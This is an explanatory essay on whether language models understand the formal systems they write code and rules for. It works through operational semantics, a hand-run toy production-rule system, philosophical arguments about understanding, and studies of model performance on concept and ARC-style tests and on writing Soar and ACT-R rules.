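# Do language models understand the formal systems they write for? Tests beyond working code

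## Formal systems, the rules written for them, and their principles

A formal system is a language with exact rules for which expressions are allowed and what each one does. Programming languages are formal systems. So are rule engines, which run collections of if-then rules, and proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs step by step. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic coding tools, now write for all of these, and much of what they write runs and passes its tests. That doesn't show that a model understands the system it writes for. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, ask whether models can reason from rules they are given or rely mainly on statistical regularities from their training. Answering this first requires a clear account of what there is to understand beyond how to write something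 that works.

### Syntax, semantics and one rule read aloud

A formal system's syntax is the set of rules for what one may write in it, and its semantics is the set of rules for what those expressions do or mean. An expression can satisfy the syntax and still be impossible to evaluate. Plotkin (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, describes a small language whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its grammar allows 5 + (7 − 11), but its subtraction rule applies only when the first number is at least as large as the second, so the evaluation cannot take a single step. Plotkin calls such an expression stuck.

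Plotkin's notes, which first circulated in 1981, gave computer science its usual way of writing an operational semantics: a definition of a language by rules that say how each step of execution changes the program's state. The state, written σ, records the value that each variable holds. Three rules, which Thimmaiah and colleagues use as their own illustration, are enough to run the one-line program x = 2 + 2:

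- E-Add: if v₃ = v₁ + v₂, then ⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃
- S-AssignStep: if ⟨e, σ⟩ → ⟨e′, σ⟩, then ⟨x = e, σ⟩ → ⟨x = e′, σ⟩
- S-Assign: if σ′ = σ[x ↦ v], then ⟨x = v, σ⟩ → ⟨ε, σ′⟩

The angle brackets pair a piece of program with a state, and the arrow means "becomes, in one step". The letter v stands for a plain number and e for any expression. σ[x ↦ v] is the state σ with x now set to v, and ε means that nothing remains to run. E-Add replaces a sum of two plain numbers with their total. S-AssignStep applies when the right-hand side of an assignment can take a step, and the whole assignment then takes that step. S-Assign applies once the right-hand side is a plain number, and the program then stores that number under the variable's name and finishes.

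Suppose x holds 0 at the start. S-Assign does not yet apply to x = 2 + 2, because 2 + 2 is not a plain number. E-Add turns 2 + 2 into 4, and S-AssignStep rewrites the statement as x = 4, but x still holds 0. S-Assign then sets x to 4, and the program ends.

In E-Add, the plus sign in ⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ is a symbol that the programmer typed, while the one in v₃ = v₁ + v₂ stands for the arithmetical operation of addition, as Plotkin points out about the equivalent rule in the notes. Only the rule connects the symbol with the operation. If the language's designer changes the premise to v₃ = v₁ − v₂, the same program stores 0. Anybody who still answers 4 is relying on a prior. For a language model, a prior is an expectation from training, such as that + means addition.

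### A toy rule system

A production rule is an if-then rule that acts when its conditions match the facts currently in memory, wherever it stands in the list, whereas programs in a language like Plotkin's run in the order they were written. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traces production rules to the logician Emil Post, who in 1943 described logical systems as rules for turning one string of symbols into another. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later used them to model human problem solving. One of their examples is a thermostat rule that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. Psychologists and AI researchers then built cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R. Each has a fixed set of memories and processing steps, for which a modeller writes production rules.

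Several production rules may match at once, so the rules alone do not determine what will happen. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Rules in Production Systems*, describe the usual solution, in which the system repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions hold, chooses which of them will fire, and makes the changes, stopping when no rule fires.

The toy system that follows is a cycle of this sort, small enough to run by hand. It holds a set of facts, each a short phrase. Given facts come from outside, and they stay until somebody outside removes them. Derived facts come from rules. Each rule has one or more conditions and adds one fact. A condition requires that some fact be in memory or, with the word "no", that it be absent; both sorts count equally. Each cycle has four steps:

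1. Match: find every rule whose conditions all hold.
2. Choose: leave out any rule that has already fired and whose conditions have held ever since. Of the rest, take the rule with the most conditions. If two rules tie, take the one higher up the list.
3. Act: add the chosen rule's fact.
4. Withdraw: remove every derived fact unless a rule that produced it still has all its conditions satisfied. Repeat this check until nothing more goes.

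The system stops when no rule is left to fire. If someone then changes the given facts, it carries out step 4 and starts a new cycle.

None of these steps is unusual. Brachman and Levesque list both specificity, the preference for more detailed conditions, and the ban on firing a rule again for the same match among the standard strategies. Without that ban, the toy system would choose its most detailed matching rule, add a fact that was already there, and repeat this forever. Step 4 resembles an option in CLIPS, a free tool for building rule-based systems. According to the CLIPS manual page *Logical Conditional Element*, a derived fact disappears when its last support disappears, while a fact entered from outside stays. CLIPS does this only where the rule's writer requests it, whereas the toy system does it for every rule.

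Here are three rules for a mail-order shop that gives its members free postage.

- Rule A: IF member, THEN add "free postage".
- Rule B: IF order and no free postage, THEN add "postage due".
- Rule C: IF order and free postage, THEN add "prepaid label".

A member places an order, so the given facts are "member" and "order". The system runs for three cycles.

| Cycle | Rules that could fire | Rule that fires | Fact added | Fact withdrawn | Derived facts afterwards |
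|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (one condition), B (two) | B | postage due | none | postage due |
| 2 | A | A | free postage | postage due | free postage |
| 3 | C | C | prepaid label | none | free postage, prepaid label |

After the third cycle no rule can fire, and the system stops. The customer has free postage and a prepaid label, as the shop wanted. But Rule B fired first because it has more conditions than Rule A, so for one cycle the memory held a charge against a member. The charge disappeared only because Rule A then made Rule B's second condition false.

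### What a writer of rules may know

Someone who wrote these rules may know only that they work. They may remember from another project that a condition like "no free postage" keeps members from paying, as it does here. A good deal of competent programming relies on this kind of knowledge.

The writer may also know what makes the rule work, namely how the system chooses between matching rules and when it retracts a fact. Somebody who knows this can explain why the charge appears in the first cycle and is gone after the second.

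The mechanism also determines what happens in new cases that no rule mentions, such as a lapsed membership. Suppose the customer's membership lapses after the system has stopped, and a clerk removes the fact "member". The system removes the free postage, since Rule A no longer supports it, and then the prepaid label, which depended on the free postage. Rule B then has a new match, and the next cycle adds "postage due".

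Another rule is meant to issue one receipt per order: IF order and no receipt, THEN add "receipt". In a system that keeps whatever its rules add, the "no receipt" condition is a sensible way to stop the rule from repeating. In the toy system, the rule never finishes. Adding the receipt makes the rule's condition false, so step 4 withdraws the receipt and the rule can fire again. This can be predicted without running the system, but only by reasoning from its mechanism, because experience with systems that lack step 4 would suggest that the rule fires once and stops.

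A formal system's principles are its mechanism and the consequences of that mechanism. They belong to the system rather than to any program written in it. The Soar manual makes much the same distinction between the architecture, which all users share, and the program that a user adds to it.

### Functional success, and why it may not be enough

Code or a set of rules has functional success when it runs and passes its checks. The postage rules pass if the check is that a member's order ends with free postage and no charge. For a script someone will run once and throw away, functional success may be enough.

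Removing step 4 leaves the member both exempt from postage and liable for it under the same three rules. Reversing step 2 instead, so that the rule with the fewest conditions goes first, makes Rule A fire and then Rule C, but the final facts are the same as before. Passing the original test did not show that the rules would fail under the first change and still work under the second. Real rule engines differ in these respects. CLIPS offers seven strategies for choosing between rules, including one that favours the more specific rule and one that favours the less specific, and a single command switches between them. *Impact of Conflict Set Resolution Strategies on Inference Efficiency in Rule-Based Systems* (Nowak-Brzezińska and Nowak, 2025) compared four strategies on seven rule bases, ranging from just over 100 rules to 150,000. Preferring the rules that matched the most recent facts gave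 the shortest running times and the fewest new facts, while preferring the more specific rules was slowest.

A fault can also go undetected. If the shop's billing program reads the memory after every cycle, it will send the member an invoice before the charge disappears, but a test that checks only the final facts will always pass.

Suppose a colleague notices the stray invoices and adds the condition "order" to Rule A. Rules A and B then have two conditions each, Rule A wins the tie because it is higher in the list, and the charge never appears. This repair also works, but only until somebody sorts the list differently. In the toy system, the order of the list is at least part of the definition. In CLIPS, rules that become ready at the same moment may have no guaranteed order, and *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, another page of the CLIPS manual, tells programmers not to rely on the order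 they observe. Whoever maintains a set of rules needs to know which correct results depend on an accidental ordering.

Rare inputs cause similar trouble in ordinary programming languages. Plotkin gives several possible meanings for "or". One requires the program to evaluate both sides before it answers. Another lets it stop as soon as the left side turns out to be true. The two agree whenever both sides finish. If the left side is true and the right side runs forever, the program answers "true" under the second meaning but never answers under the first. A programmer who has the wrong meaning in mind can pass any number of tests that lack such an input.

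### The models that do the writing

A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and it writes by choosing one token at a time. The training text includes a great deal of published code, so a correct answer may come from memorisation, meaning that the model reproduces all or part of an answer from its training data.

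Developers usually train models further on particular kinds of task. One method is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. It suits code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and it has driven much of the recent progress in both, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When the reward is for passing a test, training reinforces outputs that work. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model also learns the principles of the system.

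A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It writes a file, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. An agent can therefore arrive at working rules by trial and error, as people often do.

In a report for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that in November 2026 public models were improving rapidly at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that those skills were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

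## When a correct answer is evidence of understanding

Suppose someone gives a model the definition of the toy system and the three postage rules, and asks which derived facts a member's order leaves in memory. The model correctly answers "free postage" and "prepaid label". A model that had worked through the cycles would give this answer, but so would one that knew only that shops don't charge for postage they have promised free. Asking what the rules have added after the first cycle is more informative, because the right answer is "postage due", which is hard to guess from how shops usually behave.

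A correct answer favours the hypothesis that the model understands over some rival explanation by the ratio

P(correct answer | the model understands) ÷ P(correct answer | the rival explanation is true)

When both explanations make a correct answer likely, the ratio is close to 1 and the answer is hardly any evidence of understanding. Testers can raise the ratio by choosing questions on which a specific rival explanation, such as memorisation or a prior about shops, predicts a mistake. They also have to decide what "understands" means in the formula, which philosophers disagreed about long before language models existed.

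### Symbols without meaning

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room, receiving batches of writing in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He follows English rules for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program is never sufficient for understanding.

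Critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he would still know no Chinese. A critic can respond that the memorised program forms a second system inside the same head, and that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that this system is ignorant of it too. Searle considered this reply as well, and objected that the English-speaking part of the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. At this point each side is assuming what the other denies. Both agree on what answers would come out of the room, so asking more questions wouldn't settle the disagreement.

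Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle replied that the man inside would receive more symbols but still understand nothing "except the rules for symbol manipulation". That exception matters for formal systems. Chinese words refer to things outside the room, but the toy system would run the same way if every "free postage" in its rules and facts became "zork". Each step depends only on rules for manipulating symbols, so someone who grasped only those rules would grasp the system's principles. The man in the room knows rules of this kind, and he understands them because he reads English. Searle would not credit a language model with the same understanding, however, because in his view a programmed computer literally understands nothing.

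In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about learning. They imagined a learner that sees all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work, and nothing else. They argued that this learner could never learn what happens when the code runs, as Wu, Merrill and colleagues recount in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022). In Plotkin's terms, the learner sees countless lines like x = 2 + 2 without ever seeing the rule that turns 2 + 2 into 4.

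The best objection is that published code includes unit tests, which are short programs that check other programs. These contain assertions such as "x = 3; assert x == 3". Since programmers mostly write assertions that hold, the text carries some information about what the code does. Bender and Koller acknowledged that unit tests might supply a weak link to meaning. How much information about meaning they provide is a mathematical question that has been partly answered.

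On some versions of the position, no correct answer could be evidence of understanding. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) places meaning entirely on the human side of a conversation with a model. It bases this on what taking part in a shared practice of language requires, so no advance in technology could change its conclusion. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects that such critics judge models by criteria from particular, contestable theories of language.

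Experiments can test a weaker claim, often attached to the phrase "stochastic parrot", that models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models, including GPT-4o and a Llama model without instruction training. The languages combined features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and the prompts contained no sample sentences. Familiar word patterns often worked against the correct output. The models' output still shifted toward what the descriptions called for, and each rule was clearly followed by at least one model. Performance varied widely between models. Zimmerman and colleagues present the result as proof that some abstraction occurs, without suggesting that it equals human understanding.

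### What assertions in code can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the argument about unit tests into mathematics. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e inside the surrounding text κ. Their idealised learner can consult an oracle, which takes two expressions and a context and reveals whether the two have the same value there. The learner, μ, must turn each expression into some representation. A second machine, δ, has no access to the oracle and must judge from the representations alone whether two expressions are equal in a given context:

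⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1

If one pair of machines can do this for every language in a class, Merrill and colleagues say the class can be emulated. They treat emulation as their measure of understanding.

They proved that emulation is possible for all strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it appears. To represent an expression, μ goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries the oracle on whether each has the same value as the expression, and returns the position of the first that does. The search must end because the expression itself is somewhere in the list. In a language of whole numbers and plus signs, if shorter strings come first, μ maps both 2+2 and 1+3 to the position of "4". δ then only has to compare two positions, and strong transparency guarantees that the result holds in every context.

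Without strong transparency, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of Python-based languages in which each program defines a function, leq, that checks whether a number n written in the program is below a constant M. M differs between languages and may be infinite. The learner can ask whether leq() equals True for any n. Suppose M is infinite, so the answer is always yes, and the learner stops after trying numbers up to a million. It would have received the same answers from a language in which M is two million, so it must represent leq() identically in both. But for n = three million, leq() is true in the first language and false in the second, so δ will be wrong about one of them. If the learner stops later, the same problem arises at larger numbers.

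Some of the assumptions favor the learner. It has unlimited time, and the oracle answers truthfully about any pair of expressions in any context, whereas a real model has only the assertions that programmers happened to write. Real programming languages also fail the condition of strong transparency, because the value of a variable depends on earlier lines. The toy system fails it too, because the effect of adding a rule depends on the other rules in the list.

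The positive theorem also uses a weak standard for understanding. The machine in the proof never forms a rule for addition. It queries the oracle and searches again for each new sum, and it could not explain any of its answers. The theorem shows only that assertions contain enough information to recover which expressions are equal. The limitation in the negative theorem applies to people as well as to machines that learn from text. A human engineer who could only test numbers against a hidden limit would get stuck at the same point.

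Wu and colleagues tested the idea on small networks of about 87 million parameters. They trained these on pairs of logical formulas with equal values, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), but never showed them a formula set equal to a bare T or F. One network learned to predict the next token and the other to fill in hidden tokens. On unseen formulas, the first gave the correct value 97.0% of the time and the second 95.4%. Wu and colleagues then altered the language so that a symbol's position in a formula could invert its meaning. The next-token network's average accuracy fell to 91.1%, with large variation between prompts, and the other network's fell to chance. In this experiment, networks trained only on expressions learned what those expressions evaluate to, but context-dependent meaning made this harder.

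Bender and Koller's Java learner is no longer a good description of models trained on execution feedback, where developers run the model's programs and reward those that pass. These models are shaped by the outputs of a real interpreter. They also write the programs, which brings them a little closer to a learner that can choose its own questions for the oracle. A coding agent that prints intermediate values learns more than whether two expressions are equal. Execution feedback doesn't solve the puzzle of the hidden limit, since running leq() on any finite list of numbers gives the same information as asking the oracle. A reward for passing tests also doesn't distinguish a program that works by accident from any other program that passes.

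### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers in another tradition ask what someone who understands can do, rather than what symbols mean to a machine. In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills describes what a person can do if they understand why p is true, where q is the reason. They can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer p from q and, given p, supply q as the reason. They can also do both in a similar case with a different reason and a different result.

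For a rule system, these abilities are explaining what the system does, predicting what it will do, and deriving what follows when a rule changes. Someone who understands the toy system can explain why the postage charge comes and goes, and can predict the effect of a lapsed membership. They can also work out what would happen if the designer dropped the ban on firing a rule again for the same match. When a member placed an order, Rule B would fire on every cycle, Rule A would never fire, and the charge would stay permanently.

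A student may recite a memorised explanation of why the charge disappears without knowing what it implies. Reciting it would not satisfy Hills's list, which also requires the student to handle similar cases. The student could memorise some of those too, but not all of them, because new cases can always be made up.

People who can add still make mistakes when they are tired, so a wrong answer does not always show that an ability is missing. A language model's answers may vary with the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning it may write, and chance, and it is not obvious which of these should excuse a wrong answer. Some programmers predict a system's behaviour very well but explain it badly, so it makes sense to test explanation, prediction and rule changes separately and report a score for each. Each test needs enough cases to tell a slip from an inability.

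### The process behind the answer

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no list of abilities is enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour, using a list its programmers made of every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the tester types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass any test that fits into the hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, understanding depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on which answers it gives.

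Nobody could build this machine, because the list would be larger than the universe could hold. Block replied that he needed only a possible case, since he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is. But the objection is a strong one when the question is what counts as evidence. With ten production rules and ten facts that may or may not be given at the start, there are 3,628,800 possible rule orders and 1,024 possible starting memories, or about 3.7 billion cases before anyone changes a rule. A model that is right on a random sample of these is very unlikely to have memorised them, but it may still use a shortcut. The order of the rules matters only when rules tie, so a model that ignores order could do well on a random sample, and the tester should include plenty of ties.

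*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, tries to specify which internal processes would count as understanding. It distinguishes three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when it represents the different appearances of a thing as one thing. It understands the state of the world when it connects such representations into facts and keeps track of changes. At the highest level, principled understanding, the model has a mechanism, called a circuit, that generates facts, so it no longer relies on a memorised collection of them. In arithmetic, such a model would have a procedure for adding instead of a stored table of sums.

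Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that models run several mechanisms in parallel, which makes whatever understanding they have very unlike ours. So finding a general circuit in a model would not show that the circuit produced a particular answer, and failing to find one might reflect only the limits of the search. Information inside a model also does not always reach its output. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models often choose wrong answers even when a probe can read the right one from their internal activations. Testing for understanding therefore requires evidence about both a model's internal process and its behaviour.

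### Exams made for people

Schools infer understanding from a few dozen exam questions, and this works fairly well. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why it works and why it may fail for models. For a given concept, they define X as the set of all strings relevant to it, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each string it treats as valid and 0 to the others. The correct interpretation is f*. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a human might hold, and F_l every interpretation that a language model might hold.

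A keystone is a smallest set of questions about a concept such that any human interpretation that is correct on all of them is correct everywhere. A good exam contains keystones, and it can be short because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways.

Suppose people misread how the toy system chooses between rules in only two ways, by thinking that it picks either the rule highest in the list or the rule with the fewest conditions. A question then lists three matching rules, which have two, three and one conditions, in that order. Someone who goes by list position will choose the rule with two conditions, and someone who goes by fewest conditions will choose the rule with one. Only the correct reading leads to the rule with three, so a correct answer to this one question rules out both misreadings.

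Suppose a model prefers the rule with the most conditions unless one of the rules mentions an error, in which case it picks that one. No person would read the definition that way. The model answers the keystone correctly but will still be wrong about other rule lists. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend. The model's reading f agrees with the correct reading f* on a keystone, but f ≠ f*. They conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models and people have the same set of possible readings (F_l = F_h). A weaker condition is enough, which is that models have no misreadings that people lack.

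There is some evidence that models do have such misreadings, or at least different associations from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 models, two psychological experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned internal states less often than people did, and their lists correlated very poorly with the human ones. Larger models did no better. But the models' lists correlated well with each other. If models share peculiarities, testers should be able to identify these peculiarities and write exam questions that detect them.

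### Defining a concept and using it

To measure how often potemkins occur, Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to use each concept by classifying examples, generating new ones under given constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since replaced all three, so the results are dated.

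The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When the definition was correct, the potemkin rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying so that guessing whether an example fits a concept, which is wrong half the time, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. The other two rates are not doubled, so 40% of the answers in each of those tasks were wrong.

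A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling inflates the results. It then halves all three figures, which is a mistake for generating and editing. Its other criticisms are better. Students memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a definition is a doubtful keystone even for people. The study also has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but some of the tasks are hard for anybody. One asks for a three-by-three game with all payoffs different and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse. A person who can define Pareto optimality correctly might still get that wrong.

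Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the worry about definitions. In a simulation, they extended the keystone to require several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, which improved performance on ten further questions only modestly. They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later to classify what they had produced. On a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. This complicates the theory a little, because the framework describes a misunderstanding as a single wrong interpretation f, and a model that contradicts itself gives answers that no one interpretation would produce.

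Other work has found the same gap between explaining and applying. *CORE* (2025) asked GPT-4o to describe the concepts behind mathematics exercises it had failed through conceptual errors, and its descriptions were usually accurate. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared direct questions about what people in a story know with questions that require using this knowledge. On one benchmark, models scored 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower on the applied questions. Further help or training could close part of the gap, so a low score on applied questions does not necessarily reflect a fixed limit.

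Definitions can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) removed an essential phrase from correct definitions and asked models to judge the result. Reasoning models tended to accept the incomplete definitions because they filled in the missing part from background knowledge, while other models interpreted the definitions more literally and detected the gap. Filling gaps is harmless when the background knowledge is right, but with an unfamiliar rule system it would mean replacing the written rules with more familiar ones.

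### Newer models and exact rules

People can dispute the correct answers to questions about poems and psychological biases. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the same design to exact rules and newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule for transforming one grid into another. Normally the solver only has to apply the rule to one new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked each model to write the rule as a Python program, judge whether five pairs obeyed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and find an input for a given output.

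On 400 public puzzles, the five models solved between 63% and 89% of the usual tasks but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, no model managed more than 8%. Some of this drop is expected, since passing five tests is harder than passing one, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. The additional tests were still useful because they changed how the models ranked. Kimi K2.5 did worst on the usual tasks but passed all five additional tests almost twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

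Writing the program was among the hardest tests, and finding an input was the easiest. Mancoridis and colleagues found nearly the reverse: models defined concepts almost perfectly but made mistakes when using them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a program had to be right on hundreds of grids and an input on only one. Even so, it seems that models don't always explain concepts better than they apply them. How well they explain depends largely on whether the explanation is a familiar paragraph or an exact statement of a new rule.

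Beger and colleagues then looked at puzzles for which a model had written a correct program but made a mistake elsewhere. On the public puzzles, the mistaken answer agreed with the model's own program in only 21.1% of these cases, so most of the mistakes didn't come from faithfully applying a slightly faulty program. The figure doesn't measure how common the mistakes were, since a wrong answer always disagrees with an entirely correct program.

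There are at least two other explanations. Each test began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again from the examples and may have settled on a different one. Or it may have inferred the right rule but made a mistake in applying it. A further experiment lends some support to the second explanation. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and gave it ten new versions of the tests for each. It failed at least one version on 15 of the puzzles, but the programs it had written never failed on thousands of additional grids. An interpreter follows a program exactly, whereas the model had to apply the rule itself. When testing a model on a rule system, the tester can state the rule in full so that the model doesn't have to infer it, and can check for mistakes in applying it by comparing short cases with long ones.

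### Which disagreements a test can settle

No test of behaviour can decide between Searle and his critics, because his thought experiment assumes perfect behaviour. Nor can such a test settle the question for anyone who thinks meaning requires taking part in human practices. But Bender and Koller's claim about the Java learner can be tested, because it predicts that a model trained in a certain way will lack a certain ability. An experimenter can check this by controlling what the model learns from, as Wu and colleagues did. A commercial model's success is poor evidence against the claim, because its training may have included the results of running code.

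We can test whether a model has the abilities on Hills's list and whether a named shortcut accounts for its answers. Suppose a model with the ability would answer a certain type of question correctly 95% of the time, and one relying on the shortcut would do so 25% of the time. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the ability over the shortcut by 3.8, and five correct answers multiply them by almost 800. A single wrong answer divides the odds by 15. These figures assume that the questions are independent, since five versions of one question, all open to the same trick, provide little more evidence than one.

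Such a result is evidence only against the shortcut the tester had in mind. Another shortcut may produce the same answers, and testing for it requires a question on which it would fail. Block imagined two systems that would agree on every possible question, and only examining their internals could tell them apart. People who maintain a rule system seldom need to do that. They need to know how a model will handle the next rule change, and they can test it on similar changes beforehand.

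## What working rules and passed tests show

Suppose a robot moves around a house, and somebody wants the toy system to remember which rooms it has been in. A sensor supplies the given fact "at the kitchen" when the robot arrives there and removes it when the robot leaves. The programmer writes one rule:

- Rule K: IF at the kitchen, THEN add "kitchen visited".

The programmer tests the rule by sending the robot to the kitchen from the hall, from the garden, and from the garden through the hall. Each time, the memory ends up holding "kitchen visited", so the rule passes. When the robot then returns to the hall, the sensor removes "at the kitchen", which is Rule K's only condition, so step 4 withdraws "kitchen visited". The record lasts only while the robot is in the kitchen, when it isn't needed.

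Many misreadings of the toy system are consistent with the tests that Rule K passed. Someone could get four points of the definition backwards: whether the rule with the most or the fewest conditions goes first, whether ties go to the higher or the lower rule, whether a rule may fire again for the same match, and whether a derived fact disappears when its support does. Two readings of each point give sixteen possible systems. With Rule K alone in the list and the robot in the kitchen, eight of them behave identically, and the other eight never stop because they let a rule fire again for the same match. Repeating this test would not rule out any of the first eight, but moving the robot out of the kitchen would rule out four, because it tests whether the derived fact disappears.

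A programmer who knows step 4 can repair the program with a rule that looks pointless: IF kitchen visited, THEN add "kitchen visited". This rule fires while the robot is still in the kitchen, so two rules have now produced the fact. When Rule K no longer applies, the fact itself still satisfies the new rule's condition, which is all that step 4 requires to keep the fact. Few people would write such a rule out of habit, and someone cleaning up the code might well delete it as redundant.

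### Persistence in Soar

In Soar, the form of a rule determines whether the facts it adds persist. A Soar program works through operators, which are actions such as filling a jug. Some rules propose operators, a fixed decision procedure selects one, and other rules apply it. According to *Part I* of Soar's tutorial, if a rule tests the selected operator and changes the state, whatever it adds persists after its conditions stop holding. Whatever any other rule adds disappears as soon as that rule no longer matches.

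Rule K would therefore fail in the same way if it were carried over directly into Soar. To make the record last, a modeller has to propose an operator, such as record-visit, and let the rule that applies it add "kitchen visited". The tutorial explains that the results of operators must persist because Soar would otherwise apply an operator, lose the result, propose the same operator again and make no progress.

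According to Soar's tutorial, people sometimes find automatic retraction hard to learn, and most other rule-based systems don't have it. A language model that has read more about those other systems would wrongly expect Soar to keep results after their conditions stop holding. Tests in which no condition stops holding wouldn't reveal this mistake.

### Chatbots with human debuggers

Researchers have asked language models to write rules for Soar and ACT-R since at least 2023. Their results are more informative when compared with how well a model would have done if it knew the task and what rules usually look like, but not how the architecture runs them.

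Wu, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing LLMs for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Model Development*, asked ChatGPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard for an ACT-R model that plays a bus-driving game. The model had to find the centre line of the road and press the W key. Bard's code contained no ACT-R syntax, so they continued with ChatGPT-4 alone. They ran ChatGPT-4's first rule and corrected five mistakes by hand. One was a formal error, a missing line that declares the model. Others concerned how ACT-R works. For example, the rule didn't check that the visual system was free. The command for pressing the key also had no effect, so they replaced it with one that used ACT-R's simulated hand.

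They then asked ChatGPT-4 for the next rule in two ways. When they showed it only the corrected code, it put a question mark where ACT-R needed an equals sign, and the rules could not fire in sequence. When they also explained their corrections, it got the syntax right. The explanation may have provided information that the code alone didn't, but one rule in each condition is very little evidence.

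Wu, Souza and colleagues counted the finished ACT-R model as a success because it fired its rules in the right order. But they had supplied much of the knowledge of ACT-R themselves, so a language model that knew only common patterns could have reached the same result with their help.

The chatbots had less success in Soar, where the task was to identify a student's dominant type of intelligence. ChatGPT-4 described the architecture persuasively and mostly correctly. But its "Hello World" program, the first exercise in Soar's tutorial, lacked two details it needed to run, and the debugger kept rejecting its code. Bard recommended a "Soar Toolkit" that doesn't exist. Developers have since replaced both chatbots many times, so these failures are weak evidence about current models.

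### Rules for a household robot

In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, Zhu and Simmons (2024) automated the debugging. They built their own architecture in Python to control a robot in a simulated kitchen, and GPT-4 wrote the production rules. When no rule covers the robot's situation, GPT-4 chooses an action, states in English a general rule that would lead to it, and turns the rule into code. The system then tests the rule on the situation it came from. If the rule's conditions fail there, GPT-4 receives the error and tries again.

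A rule can pass this replay and still be flawed. Some of GPT-4's rules included conditions that merely happened to be true at the time, and a critique generated with a second prompt suggested removing them. Other rules were too broad. One told the robot to pick up an object whenever it saw the object and had an empty gripper, even if the object was already where it belonged. The robot would then pick it up and put it back forever, so the system checks for loops and prompts GPT-4 for a different action when it finds one.

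Training on five kinds of task produced 27 rules. Zhu and Simmons then gave the robot 45 tasks in a different kitchen, which involved finding objects, slicing them or clearing the countertops. It completed all of them and asked GPT-4 for help on only three, where the object it was looking for wasn't there.

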